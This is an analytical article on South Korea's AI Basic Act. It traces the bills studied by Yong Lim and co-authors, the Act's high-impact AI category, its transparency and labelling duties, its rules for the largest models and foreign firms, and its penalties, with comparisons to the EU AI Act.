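# Yong Lim on Korea's AI Basic Act and its risk-based design

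## Yong Lim's analysis of the bills that led to the Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. It came into force on 22 January 2026, making Korea the second jurisdiction, after the European Union, with a comprehensive AI law. Its full title, the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, covers both parts of the law. One part supports the AI industry with data centres, training data and help for small firms. The other places duties on businesses according to the risk of what they offer. Those duties don't apply to most AI systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. The heavier duties apply to "high-impact AI", which is AI in listed fields such as healthcare and energy that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. Legislators spent more than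 four years arguing over how much weight to give each part.

Yong Lim has followed that argument as a scholar and, to some extent, as a participant. Lim is an associate professor at Seoul National University School of Law who specialises in competition and governance in digital markets, according to the OECD's profile *Yong Lim*. Lim wrote a Harvard doctoral thesis on antitrust law and personal data, and practised at the Seoul law firm Kim & Chang before entering academia, according to Competition Policy International's *Yong Lim*. Lim co-founded the university's AI Policy Initiative, or SAPI, and has directed it since 2017. SAPI has taken part in the kind of company self-regulation that Lim's work on the bills discusses. It worked with Naver, which runs Korea's most popular search engine, on the AI ethics principles that Naver published in February 2021. Naver and SAPI then published a report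 on how the principles came about and, in December 2022, case studies of their use in Naver's products.

### Statute, decree and guideline

*A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024) describes a Korean framework act as an umbrella law that provides a basis for secondary laws and policies. Much of the detail is therefore left to lower-level rules. The National Assembly passes the statute, a presidential decree (the "enforcement decree") fills in what the statute leaves open, and ministries issue notices and guidelines on how businesses should comply.

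The Act lets the government add to its list of high-impact fields without a new vote. In CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, item (j) is student assessment in schools, and item (k) is any other area with a significant impact on life, safety or basic rights "as prescribed by Presidential Decree". Four days after the Act passed, the law firm Shin & Kim told clients in *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) that the decree would settle the scope of high-impact AI and the criteria for meeting the duties, while notices and guidelines would spell out matters such as risk management and human oversight.

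The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which also promotes the AI industry, drafts these lower layers. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, the ministry missed its target of releasing a draft decree by the end of June 2025. It opened the decree's 40-day public notice period only on 12 November, and the period ended on 22 December, one month before the Act took effect.

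A vague clause in the framework bills that came before the Act is not always a defect, since a decree may make it more precise later. But a decree can only fill in duties that the statute creates, so it cannot oblige a company to do what the statute only encourages it to try.

### Promotion first, regulation later

*A Tough Balancing Act* is Lim's main published work on the subject. Lim wrote it with Do Hyun Park of the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology and Eunjung Cho of ETH Zurich, and the three share equal credit. It appeared in July 2024, five months before the Act passed, so it assesses bills rather than the law now in force. Lim does not appear to have published an analysis of the enacted text.

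The article is a policy history. Its thesis is that Korea promoted AI first and left regulation for later, and that legislators who then tried to pursue both innovation and safety wrote bills that conflicted with one another and were sometimes internally inconsistent.

For the first part of the thesis, Park and colleagues review a decade of government documents. A 2016 master plan listed an ethical and legal framework among its main tasks, but early policy was mostly about growth, and officials worried that early intervention would stifle innovation. Park and colleagues do not endorse that worry. They call the effect of regulation on innovation hotly debated and say it depends on the country. A National Strategy in December 2019 was the first government initiative to deal specifically with AI's effects on society, though it did not detail how to govern the technology.

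Those details came a year later, on 23 December 2020, when all the ministries jointly issued the Human-centered Artificial Intelligence Ethical Standards, a non-binding document on trustworthy AI with three basic principles and ten requirements. Park and colleagues find the principles fairly conventional. The document stood out for making industrial growth one of its primary goals, with the stated aim of "creating a self-regulatory environment" that would avoid constraints on research and industry.

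Park and colleagues add that the state had an outsized part even in self-regulation, nudging companies through incentives, administrative guidance and direct talks. They cite similarities between company and government guidelines as evidence of this influence. This part of their case is weaker, because Kakao, which runs the country's leading messaging app, published its algorithm charter in January 2018 and Samsung published its AI principles in 2019, both before the 2020 standards. The standards also resembled guidance from around the world, so companies and ministries may have drawn on the same models.

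Korea was also active abroad, for instance chairing the expert group that drafted the OECD's AI principles. Park and colleagues argue that this mostly did not conflict with its promotion-first policy at home, since the international texts relied on voluntary compliance and put little pressure on Korea to change.

### AlphaGo and Lee Luda

In the article's account, two events changed what the Korean public thought AI could do. One came in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at go, a board game that many people had thought too complex for machines to win at that level. The public was shocked, then fascinated, and Park and colleagues judge the overall effect on public opinion to have been positive. Several bills followed in the National Assembly, most of them about fostering new technology.

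The second event was a scandal over Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a twenty-year-old female student, which the start-up ScatterLab launched in December 2020. ScatterLab had trained its language model on real conversations, and the chatbot replied by retrieving whole sentences from a database of messages by women in their twenties. It drew hundreds of thousands of users in less than a month. Users then found it making discriminatory remarks and disclosing personal data, and ScatterLab suspended the service and later scrapped the model.

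The Personal Information Protection Commission, Korea's privacy regulator, opened an investigation in January 2021 and imposed corrective measures and fines that April. It found that ScatterLab had collected user IDs and messaging conversations through its other services without proper consent and had used them to build the chatbot. Since 2020 Korean law had allowed companies to process pseudonymised data (data with the identifying details removed or replaced) without consent for scientific research. The regulator refused ScatterLab this exception because the company had not done enough to pseudonymise the conversations and because sending people's actual sentences out through a chatbot was not scientific research.

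Park and colleagues call this the first case in which Korean authorities treated a failure of AI governance as a breach of existing law. They say it pushed companies to review their practices and added to doubts about whether self-regulation was enough. ScatterLab was found to have broken a privacy law, and the violations they describe all concern its handling of data, not the discriminatory remarks that had caused much of the outcry. Although Park and colleagues do not make this point, a legislator who wanted to address those remarks had a reason to look for a different kind of statute.

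In October 2022, ScatterLab released a new version that generated its own sentences instead of retrieving ones people had written. The government also paid more attention to trustworthiness after the scandal, but Park and colleagues see no fundamental shift away from its preference for flexible self-regulation.

### The bills compared

The article lists six bills from the 20th National Assembly, all of which lapsed in May 2020. The number grew in the next Assembly, and two bills from 2021 with similar names show how far opinion had split.

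Nearly three quarters of the Act on Artificial Intelligence, proposed on 19 July 2021, dealt with developing and using AI. One chapter covered trustworthiness, but it stated only that developers should "endeavor" to achieve it and set no sanction for failing to comply.

The Act on Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence followed on 24 November. It placed specific legal obligations on developers and business operators, and for "high-risk AI" it added a deliberative committee, further duties and rights for users. High-risk AI meant AI with a significant impact on lives, safety and fundamental rights, in seven categories:

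- AI related to human life
- biometric identification
- the running of major infrastructure such as transport, water and electricity
- hiring and the evaluation of staff
- essential services, including emergency services and loan ratings
- state powers such as investigation and prosecution that could violate fundamental rights
- immigration, asylum and border control

Park and colleagues say the differences between the two bills reflect the views that diverged after the Lee Luda scandal. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The European Commission published its proposal for the EU AI Act in April 2021, between the scandal and the second bill, and most of the seven categories have close counterparts in it. Park and colleagues note the resemblance and say that Korean legislators were watching the European law, but they cite no committee records or sponsors' statements that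 would show how much each influence mattered.

A 2022 bill on fostering the AI industry and securing its trustworthiness was an attempt at a middle course. It kept the category of high-risk AI but reduced operators' obligations to notification, and it made the government responsible for building the infrastructure of trust. It also included the principle of "preferential permission and ex-post regulation", under which the state allows a new technology first and deals with any harm afterwards. The wording came from Korea's general statute on administrative regulation, as it stood in 2018. Park and colleagues argue that including it in an AI bill signalled a willingness to accept some risk.

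In 2023 a consolidated bill combined the pending proposals, including the three just described. Industry objected to the strict requirements for high-risk AI, civil society groups objected to the permissive principle, and the bill stalled. According to a note in the paper, the bill's original text was not yet public, so readers could not check the paper's description against it.

Two more bills from 2023 emphasized accountability. The bill on Artificial Intelligence Accountability tightened the duties of high-risk operators and gave users a wide range of rights, but breaches carried only civil penalties, not administrative or criminal ones. The bill on Artificial Intelligence Accountability and Regulation went further by adding high-risk categories, prohibiting some AI altogether, and imposing criminal sanctions on people who developed or used prohibited AI. It still contained a provision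 on preferential permission and ex-post regulation.

Park and colleagues write that this last combination "seems incongruous", and it is their clearest example of an internally inconsistent bill. A defender of the bill could answer that it permits everything by default and that the prohibitions are exceptions, as in many other statutes. That answer is less convincing for the systems that the bill neither banned nor left alone. Duties that apply before any harm has happened are hard to reconcile with a promise to regulate afterwards, and a court or a ministry would have had to decide which prevailed.

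In their comments on the bills, Lim and the co-authors keep returning to three questions, though they never set them out as a checklist. They consider whether the duties are concrete enough for a business to know what it must do, whether a business that does nothing faces a sanction, and whether the parts of the bill fit together. The July 2021 bill had weak duties and no sanctions, but it was consistent because it hardly tried to regulate. The harshest bill of 2023 had both duties and sanctions but was inconsistent. The same questions suit the enacted Act, although Lim and the co-authors did not apply them to it.

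### Other people's objections and the authors' forecast

Park and colleagues also report criticism made by others. They write that one camp in Korea wanted a precautionary law on the European model. The reply, which they attribute to Claudio Novelli and colleagues and to the legal scholar Sangchul Park (not the article's first author), was that sorting AI into prohibited and high-risk types without enough empirical evidence could lead to too much or too little regulation. They also cite the National Human Rights Commission of Korea, which in July 2023 criticised proposals that aimed to prevent AI risks but tolerated them through ex-post regulation or a lack of sanctions.

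Lim and the co-authors do not adopt the complaint about evidence as their own. They agree with the Human Rights Commission that the bills are incongruous, but they do not join it in treating sanctions as necessary. They recommend, in general terms, a mix of measures that serves innovation and safety in the long run and does no serious damage to either when one has to come first. They do not name a bill that achieves this or say which duties or penalties it would need.

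They expected the National Assembly to weigh the merits and drawbacks of each AI proposal rather than simply adopt a foreign framework. Korea has often borrowed proven laws from more experienced jurisdictions, but a foreign AI framework might reflect different economic and geopolitical conditions. The prediction was cautious, since only a close copy of another country's law would clearly have refuted it.

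### From nineteen bills to one Act

The bills that Park and colleagues had compared lapsed when the 21st National Assembly's term ended in May 2024. By November, members of the new Assembly had proposed 19 bills that went into the Act, according to Shin & Kim and *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (the Future of Privacy Forum counts 20). Ruling-party members sponsored five of the 19, opposition members sponsored twelve, and the two sides sponsored two together. The government's emphasis had not changed much. Kang Do-hyun, then second vice minister at MSIT, told the news service MLex before the vote that the proposal "is not a law for regulation" and was basically meant to promote innovation.

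A subcommittee merged the bills into a single text, and the science and ICT committee approved it on 26 November. A week later President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Town reports in *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations* that the announcement was so unexpected that the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, at first thought the broadcast was an AI-generated video. Yoon was then impeached, but the Legislation and Judiciary Committee still passed the bill on 17 December. The full Assembly approved it on 26 December by 260 votes to one with three abstentions, a count given in the press report *New sweeping AI law leaves tech industry unsure, unprepared ahead of next* (2025).

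## Which systems count as high-impact AI and whom the rules protect

Under Article 2 of the Act, an AI system is high-impact if it may significantly affect or endanger life, physical safety or basic rights and is used in a listed field. CSET's translation lists ten fields, followed by an open-ended item (k). Most of the ten are defined by reference to an existing statute, such as the Energy Act or the Medical Devices Act. The Act does not define hiring this way, and mentions it only as an example, alongside loan assessments, of judgments that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations.

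The stricter of the two 2021 bills, the Act on Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence, had seven categories of high-risk AI. Most remain in the AI Basic Act in some form, though several are narrower.

| Category in the 2021 bill | Closest field in the Act | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AI related to human life | Healthcare provision; medical devices; nuclear materials and facilities | Specific fields in place of a general phrase |
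| Biometric identification | Biometric data in criminal investigations and arrests | Narrower |
| Major infrastructure such as transport, water and electricity | Energy supply; drinking-water production; transport | Kept as separate fields |
| Hiring and the evaluation of staff | Judgments affecting a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments | Hiring kept, staff evaluation no longer named |
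| Essential services, including emergency services and loan ratings | Loan assessments, as above; public bodies' decisions on public services | Loans kept, emergency services no longer named |
| State powers such as investigation and prosecution | Biometric data in criminal investigations and arrests | Mostly dropped |
| Immigration, asylum and border control | None | Dropped |
| None | Student assessment from preschool to secondary school | Added |

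A category that the Act no longer names may still fall within a broader one. For example, staff evaluation is probably a judgment affecting a person's rights. Some immigration decisions might count as decisions by public bodies, though that category mainly concerns public services.

### From "high-risk" to "high-impact"

The new name dates from November 2024, when the bills were merged. Sangchul Park's *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026) traces it partly to a Canadian bill that used the same term and lapsed in January 2025. The name's sponsor in Korea was Lee Haemin, a lawmaker who had worked at Google.

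Lee explained the choice in The Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*. Lee said that either name would cover much the same industries, but that the law's purpose would differ. A law can place obligations on the makers and direct users of a service and still leave out the people it affects. Lee gave the example of a celebrity whose voice a company had used to train a voice model. The celebrity may never use the product but still needs protection from it.

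The example does not fit the law well, because none of the ten fields covers voice models. Lee's broader aim did influence Article 2, which defines an "affected person" separately from a "user", someone who receives an AI product or service. But most of the Act's duties refer to users.

Jungmi Bang, a legal scholar at Myongji University, argues that the term also spares products the stigma of a "high-risk" label and lowers compliance costs. But she sees a possible constitutional problem, because the term may be too vague to satisfy the principle that laws must be clear.

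### How an operator classifies a system

Suppose a software vendor sells a CV-screening system to a company, and the company rejects an applicant because of the system's score. Hiring is a listed field, so under Article 33 the vendor must review whether the system is high-impact before offering it.

If the vendor is unsure whether its system is high-impact, it may ask the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) to confirm, but it does not have to. Under MSIT's guideline on operators' duties (*고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*), a business that already considers its system high-impact can start carrying out the duties without asking.

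The ministry's guideline on impact assessment, *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026), reproduces the confirmation procedure from the draft decree. The vendor submits an overview of the product, an overview of the training data, and material on how the system works in use and what results it gives. MSIT then considers:

- whether the system operates in a listed field
- how serious and how frequent the risks to life, safety and basic rights are, and what is particular to the field
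- the vendor's own review
- the advice of an expert committee, if MSIT has consulted one
- any further matters that MSIT has set out in a public notice.

MSIT has 30 days to reply and may extend this once by up to 30 days. A vendor that disagrees has ten days to ask for reconfirmation, which requires the expert committee's advice and can take another 30 days. In *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, Charles Mok (2026) predicts that this will delay some launches. Only businesses that choose to ask would face the delay, but those with borderline products have the most reason to ask.

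For the CV-screening system, a second guideline probably matters more than this procedure. MSIT published it on the day the Act took effect, with criteria and examples for each field. According to Sangchul Park, the hiring entry covers only fully automated hiring. The system therefore falls inside the category if it rejects applicants by itself, but probably outside it if it ranks them and a recruiter decides whom to reject. MSIT has said that few current uses qualify apart from highly automated self-driving cars, and it describes the rules as aimed at future risks. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released revised high-impact AI decision guidelines* (2026) records that MSIT released a revised version on 29 January, a week after the Act took effect.

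The Act's definition does not require full automation. A score can determine an applicant's outcome even when a recruiter formally makes the decision, especially if the recruiter has hundreds of CVs to review and follows nearly every recommendation. MSIT's narrow reading spares many businesses from the duties, but it also gives vendors a reason to leave a nominal final step to a person. A court could read the Act more broadly because MSIT's guideline does not bind courts.

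### What the operator then has to do

Assume, then, that the system rejects applicants without human review. Article 34 requires the vendor to:

- draw up and operate a risk management plan
- explain, as far as is technically feasible, the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the data used to train it
- draw up and operate a plan to protect users
- have people manage and oversee the system
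- keep documents showing what it has done to make the system safe and trustworthy.

The decree makes some of this more specific. The vendor must post the main points of its risk management, explanation and user protection plans at its premises or on its website, but may leave out trade secrets. It must also publish the name and contact details of the person who oversees the system, and keep evidence of its measures for five years.

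The vendor has a lot of freedom elsewhere. The Ministry of Science and ICT's duty guideline allows existing staff to take on risk management alongside their other work. Depending on the risk, human overseers can be involved constantly or intervene only in exceptional cases. The vendor can explain results in detail when they seriously affect users' rights and in general terms when they don't.

Lim and the co-authors asked whether a business could tell from the bills what it had to do. Lim does not appear to have commented on the high-impact category, but its duties are only partly clear by that standard. A vendor can easily check whether it has published a contact name and kept its records, but not whether its risk plan or human oversight is good enough. MSIT acknowledges in its guideline that Article 34 states the duties at a conceptual level, which is why it wrote the guideline. However,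 the guideline is not binding, and under Article 34 MSIT can only recommend that operators follow the more detailed measures in its official notice.

Some vagueness is unavoidable in a law that covers both nuclear plants and CV screening. Sangchul Park complains that the guidelines do not make up for it, because they give every field much the same list of procedures. A rejected applicant needs to know the criteria for the decision, while people living near a nuclear plant are better served by safety standards, test protocols and incident logs. Kim and Omaar (2025) take a more industry-minded position in *통합적 접근의 명암*, a paper for the American think tank ITIF. They expect the high-impact designation to create administrative work rather than real accountability.

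The decree limits duplicated work. If a reseller supplies the CV-screening system without significantly changing its function, the law treats the reseller as having met the first three duties to the extent that the original vendor has met them. This weakens Park's objection that the rules overburden resellers, many of them start-ups, though they still have to arrange human oversight and keep documents. Park also says the guidelines do not explain how responsibilities shift when a business repurposes a system. The duty guideline does cover one important case. A business that builds a general-purpose model into its own high-impact product takes on a developer's duties.

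### The impact assessment

Under Article 35, operators need only "endeavor" to assess a high-impact system's effect on people's basic rights before offering it. The same verb weakened the trustworthiness duties in the July 2021 bill. An operator that skips the assessment faces no corrective order or fine, but it may lose public-sector customers because state bodies must give priority consideration to products that have been assessed.

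Under the draft decree, an assessment identifies the people and groups the system may affect and the rights at stake. It also covers the likely social and economic effects, the measures used to evaluate them, and plans for preventing or repairing harm. In *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인*, the ministry suggests writing out scenarios in which the system's operation could threaten a right. Its examples for hiring include collecting too much personal information, learning from biased data, and discriminating through a proxy, a variable that closely tracks a trait such as sex.

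This is the part of the Act's regulatory framework most clearly directed at people like the applicant. Vendors don't have to follow the guideline, but one that followed it carefully would have to think about who might lose a job opportunity because of its product.

### Whether the hiring company is an operator or a user

Under the Act, "AI business operators" include businesses that develop and provide AI, and businesses that use a developer's AI to provide their own AI products or services. The vendor is an operator under any reading of the Act. The hiring company is harder to classify because it uses the vendor's system but does not provide an AI product to anyone.

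MSIT classifies the hiring company in its classification guideline; the decree does not do so explicitly. The guideline does not count businesses that use AI internally for their own work as operators, so the company is a user and the applicant is an affected person, as Sangchul Park explains in a nearly identical example. Under the impact-assessment guideline, which applies the same scheme to schools, the business selling a student assessment service is the operator, the school or teacher is the user, and the student is the affected person.

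The duty guideline is less clear. It includes a question from a business that has bought a system and "simply operates" it. According to the answer, such an operator must also have a risk management plan, though it can rely on the developer's measures if it has not significantly changed the system. On its own, this answer could easily describe the hiring company. CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology firms, had already complained that the draft rules used "AI business operator" too broadly and inconsistently. It wanted "user" to mean the final recipient of an AI product, not a business that builds AI into its own services.

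Park thinks a court could well reject MSIT's classification. The phrase "by use of" in the Act suggests a company that deploys someone else's system, and legislators were working from a European regulatory model that covers such companies. MSIT can reasonably reply that the definition also requires the business to provide an AI product or service. A business that builds a CV-screening product on another firm's AI model both uses someone else's system and provides a product, so the definition makes sense even if it excludes companies that use the product to hire.

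### What the rejected applicant can demand

On MSIT's reading, the vendor must tell the hiring company in advance that the product uses high-impact AI, but neither business has a corresponding duty to tell the applicant. The vendor's protection plan is likewise for the hiring company. The duty guideline recommends, but does not require, considering affected persons when the system directly affects someone other than the user.

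The applicant has a better claim under privacy law. Hwawoo's *개인정보위, 「자동화된 결정에 대한 조치기준」 행정예고* (2024) describes a provision of the Personal Information Protection Act that took effect on 15 March 2024. If a fully automated system uses personal data to make a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or duties, that person can refuse the decision or demand an explanation. The applicant would normally make the demand to the hiring company, because it controls the data. According to Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*, the privacy regulator issued criteria in September 2024 for deciding what counts as an automated decision and when a company can limit the right to refuse.

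The regulator also planned guidelines for recruitment. According to The Korea Times' *Gov't to set up guidelines for responsible AI use in hiring* (2024), they would cover explanations to applicants who failed an AI system's criteria and let applicants reject results if nobody had properly explained the method beforehand. Private companies would not have to follow them.

Privacy law therefore fills part of the gap, but it has the same weakness as the Act's hiring criteria. If a recruiter genuinely takes part in the decision, the applicant may lose both the protection of the high-impact rules and the right to refuse an automated decision.

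### The same rejection under the EU AI Act

The EU gives each business in the example its own responsibilities. The vendor is a "provider" and must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The hiring company is a "deployer" and must oversee and monitor the system while it is in use and inform the people it makes decisions about. The applicant is an affected person and can ask for an explanation under Article 86.

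The two laws also differ in timing. An EU provider must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements, before placing it on the market. A Korean operator must review the system's classification beforehand, but MSIT's confirmation covers only whether the system is high-impact, not whether it is safe. Most of the other Korean duties concern how the operator manages the system over time.

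Bang considers the European approach more certain because it combines listed sectors with mandatory assessments. Korea's Act also lists its fields, which weakens the first part of that contrast. The Korean category is uncertain because the Act lists a broad field such as hiring, while MSIT picks out the fully automated systems within it.

An applicant in the EU cannot yet rely on most of this. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July and covers AI used in employment. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as CV screening, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products. The delay was partly meant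 to give companies time to obtain the technical standards and guidance they need to comply. Korea's narrower, weaker rules are already in force.

### Did MSIT change whom the Act protects?

Sangchul Park argues that MSIT used the decree and guidelines, instead of seeking an amendment, to change whom the Act regulates and protects. Legislators had modelled the Act on European law, which makes developers and deployers protect the people their systems affect. After businesses worried that merely using AI would bring them under the new rules, MSIT took deployers off the list of regulated businesses and treated them as users who need protection. It passed many of their intended duties to developers and resellers.

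Park compares the result to telecommunications law, under which a carrier owes duties to its customers, and notes that the part of MSIT responsible for AI policy grew out of the old telecommunications regulator. Telephone customers need this protection because carriers have power over them. A start-up selling CV-screening software to a large employer has no such power. The employer can protect itself by contract, but the job applicant has no contract with the start-up. The start-up never meets the applicant and has to guess how the employer will use the system, so Park expects its impact assessments to be largely imaginary.

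This describes the applicant's position convincingly but puts too much of the blame on MSIT. The National Assembly passed Articles 31 and 34 with the word "users" in them, and Park acknowledges that legislators made mistakes in defining the protected groups. If MSIT had classed the hiring company as an operator, the company would have had to manage risks and oversee the system. But it would still have been unclear whether its duty to protect "users" covered applicants, who receive no AI product or service from the company.

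The best defence of MSIT is that the alternative would have been expensive, because every employer, bank or hospital using a listed system might have needed its own plans and records. A vendor can test a system once for all its customers. Privacy law also gives the applicant a direct claim against the employer. This defence is strongest for faults in the software, such as bias learned from training data. It is weaker when the employer chooses a bad cut-off score or ignores the vendor's instructions, because the vendor may never find out.

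Park advised MSIT against the European model in 2021 and later chaired a subcommittee whose draft was the basis for an instruction from the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy. The council told MSIT to amend the Act to protect affected persons instead of users, and to divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. MSIT has formed a task force to prepare the amendment. Park's own proposals would require deployers to tell affected people that they are using AI, but could initially limit impact assessments to public bodies. A private company would then have to tell applicants that it used AI, but might not have to assess the system's impact.

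### No prohibited AI

The EU bans some AI practices whatever safeguards a business offers. According to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules also adds bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. These bans take effect on 2 December 2026. The Korean Act bans no AI practice. The article headings published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), which include the amendments of 20 January, mention no prohibitions.

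Korean civil society groups had pressed for bans on certain uses of AI throughout the legislative process. The digital-rights network APC (2025) lists the lack of bans among the main controversies over the Act, along with the narrow scope of high-impact AI and the weak rights and remedies of affected persons. The argument for bans is that some uses are unacceptable even if the operator keeps good records and assigns someone to oversee them.

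When The Asia Business Daily raised the criticism, Lee answered that "you cannot regulate imagination". This is a poor argument against banning practices that already exist, such as making sexual images of real people without their consent. Lee's other argument is better. A framework act can set out general rules and leave specific prohibitions to laws for particular fields, where legislators can define the conduct more precisely and decide who should answer for it. A ban placed among the duties of AI business operators might not cover individuals who misuse their products. But this argument depends on the National Assembly passing the specific laws.

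A bill on AI in public services would give people the right to an explanation of an AI decision, to object and have it reviewed, and to seek redress. Twelve lawmakers led by Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party introduced it on 2 September 2026, ZDNet Korea reported the next day. A new subcommittee would investigate violations and order corrections. The bill also provides for high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment before a service begins, which would bring back the older term "high-risk" and a check closer to the European one. It contains no general list of banned practices. Its sponsors present it as a special law for public services and citizens' rights alongside the Act, so it would more clearly help someone whom an AI system had wrongly denied a welfare benefit than an applicant rejected by a private company.

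## Labelling, penalties and the balance between promotion and regulation

On MSIT's reading, few current products count as high-impact AI. Many more businesses have duties under Article 31, the Act's transparency provision, because it also covers generative AI such as chatbots and image generators. Cooley, a law firm, describes three duties:

- telling users in advance that a product or service uses generative or high-impact AI
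- labelling the output of generative AI as AI-generated
- giving clear notice when AI has produced sound, images or video that people would find hard to tell from the real thing.

The decree and MSIT's guidelines give businesses considerable choice in how they notify users and label AI-generated content. In an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Eichen explains that the advance notice can go on the product, in its manual, in the terms of service or at the place of service. A label can be visible, audible or machine-readable (for example, a watermark or metadata hidden in the file). A business that uses a machine-readable label must still tell people once, in words, that AI made the content. The label can appear in the surrounding interface if the content stays inside the service, but it must be in the content itself if users can download or share it.

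A hidden label is never enough for a realistic fake. A generated video of this kind must show a logo throughout, although an artistic work may use a less intrusive notice if a prominent one would spoil it.

Businesses don't have to give notice when the use of AI is already obvious, or when they use AI only for their own internal work, as the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook explains in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026). Many large Korean firms belong to business groups, and it is unclear whether the second exemption covers an AI tool that one company builds and its sister companies also use, since each is a separate legal entity. In October 2026, the Federation of Korean Industries, a big-business lobby, asked MSIT to clarify this, according to Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026). It also asked for a narrower definition of generative AI. The Act defines it as AI that imitates the structure and characteristics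 of its input data, and the federation fears this could include software that only produces scores or probabilities.

Labelling causes more confusion than any other part of the Act. ETNews reported in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026) that MSIT's help desk had received 461 online queries by late September, including 212 about transparency and 117 about high-impact AI. One complaint was that hidden watermarks are hardly worth using if a business has to add a notice anyway.

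### An advertising studio's video

Suppose an advertising studio types a prompt into an online video generator, downloads a thirty-second clip of a realistic but non-existent woman praising a face cream, and publishes it as an advertisement.

The company that offers the generator is an AI business operator. Its clip looks real and will leave the service, so the company must show a logo on it for all thirty seconds. The studio has no such duty because someone who merely uses AI output to make their own content is a user under the Act, according to Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026). If the studio launched a website where clients could generate their own advertisements, it would be providing an AI service and would have to label the results, even if another firm had built the model.

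Article 31 binds only AI business operators, so it does not appear to stop the studio from cropping the logo out of the clip. Viewers of the advertisement would then see no label, even though the generator's provider had complied fully.

Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, the provider must mark its output as AI-generated in a machine-readable format. A business that uses the system to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, so the studio would have its own duty. Lee Kwang-wook notes that the EU's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, while its rules for high-risk AI have been postponed.

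Two Korean bills from July 2026 would change the labelling rules, according to iNews24's *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (2026). Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party proposes that model developers add machine-readable marks and that service providers add labels people can recognise. This would help a small service provider that cannot embed a watermark in another firm's model. It would not obviously bind the studio, which is neither a model developer nor a service provider. Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party proposes exempting simple editing, such as colour correction or generating a background. That would help a studio that had filmed a real actress and used AI only for the scenery behind her.

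ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) argues that Korea should abolish mandatory labels. People can remove them, foreign sites will still carry unlabelled material, and a label does not stop fraud or harassment. ITIF prefers laws against particular harms and voluntary standards for recording where content came from. The cropped logo supports the first objection. But specific laws and labels can coexist, and Korea already has both. According to the Stimson Center, Korea bans election deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote, and making sexual deepfakes for distribution carries a sentence of up to five years in prison. Labels are most useful for content from businesses that comply, but viewers may take a missing label as a sign that a clip is real.

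### The largest models and foreign firms

Article 32 adds safety duties for the developers of very large models. Under the decree, a model is covered only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a count of the calculations performed
- it represents the state of the art
- it could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or basic rights.

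The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and have a system for handling safety incidents. According to Eichen, MSIT's guidelines call for a first report within 24 hours of learning about an incident, a second on the response within seven days and a third on the resolution within 15 days.

ITIF objects that computing power is a poor measure of danger. The other two conditions partly address this objection because they can exclude a huge but harmless model, but the rules still don't cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Korean figure, so Korea's rules will probably cover fewer models.

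Foreign AI businesses without an office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if their total revenue in the previous year exceeded 1 trillion won, their revenue from AI services exceeded 10 billion won, or they averaged more than one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year. The representative answers government inquiries and handles safety reports. The US government's International Trade Administration says the duty may also apply to a company that MSIT has fined for disobeying an order.

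Kyoungsic Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* (2025), argues that the thresholds for appointing a representative spare all but the largest technology companies. The first threshold does, but another is only 10 billion won (about $7 million), and a company has to meet only one for the rule to apply. ITIF makes the opposite complaint, that the rule singles out foreign firms. This also seems overstated, since MSIT can already reach a domestic company at its Korean address, and the representative gives it a comparable point of contact for a company based abroad.

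### From investigation to fine

MSIT can demand documents, inspect a business and order it to correct a breach or suspend a service. It can also impose a fine of up to 30 million won, about $21,000. According to Cooley, a business can be fined for not telling users that it uses AI, not having a domestic representative when it needs one, disobeying an order or refusing an inspection.

A missing label is not on the list. If the list is complete, a company that tells users its video generator runs on AI but leaves the logo off the clips would first receive an order, and MSIT could fine it only for disobeying that order. The Stimson Center reads the Act differently. It writes that xAI could face the maximum fine for failing to label the sexually explicit images that its model Grok was making from ordinary photographs in January 2026.

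Lim and the co-authors compared the bills partly on sanctions, and here the Act improves on the July 2021 bill, which had none. Oddly, though, on Cooley's list, failure to give the simple advance notice can be fined directly, while enforcement of the stricter rule for realistic fakes requires MSIT to issue an order first.

MSIT has promised a grace period of at least one year from 22 January 2026, during which it will generally postpone investigations and fines. The International Trade Administration notes an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations.

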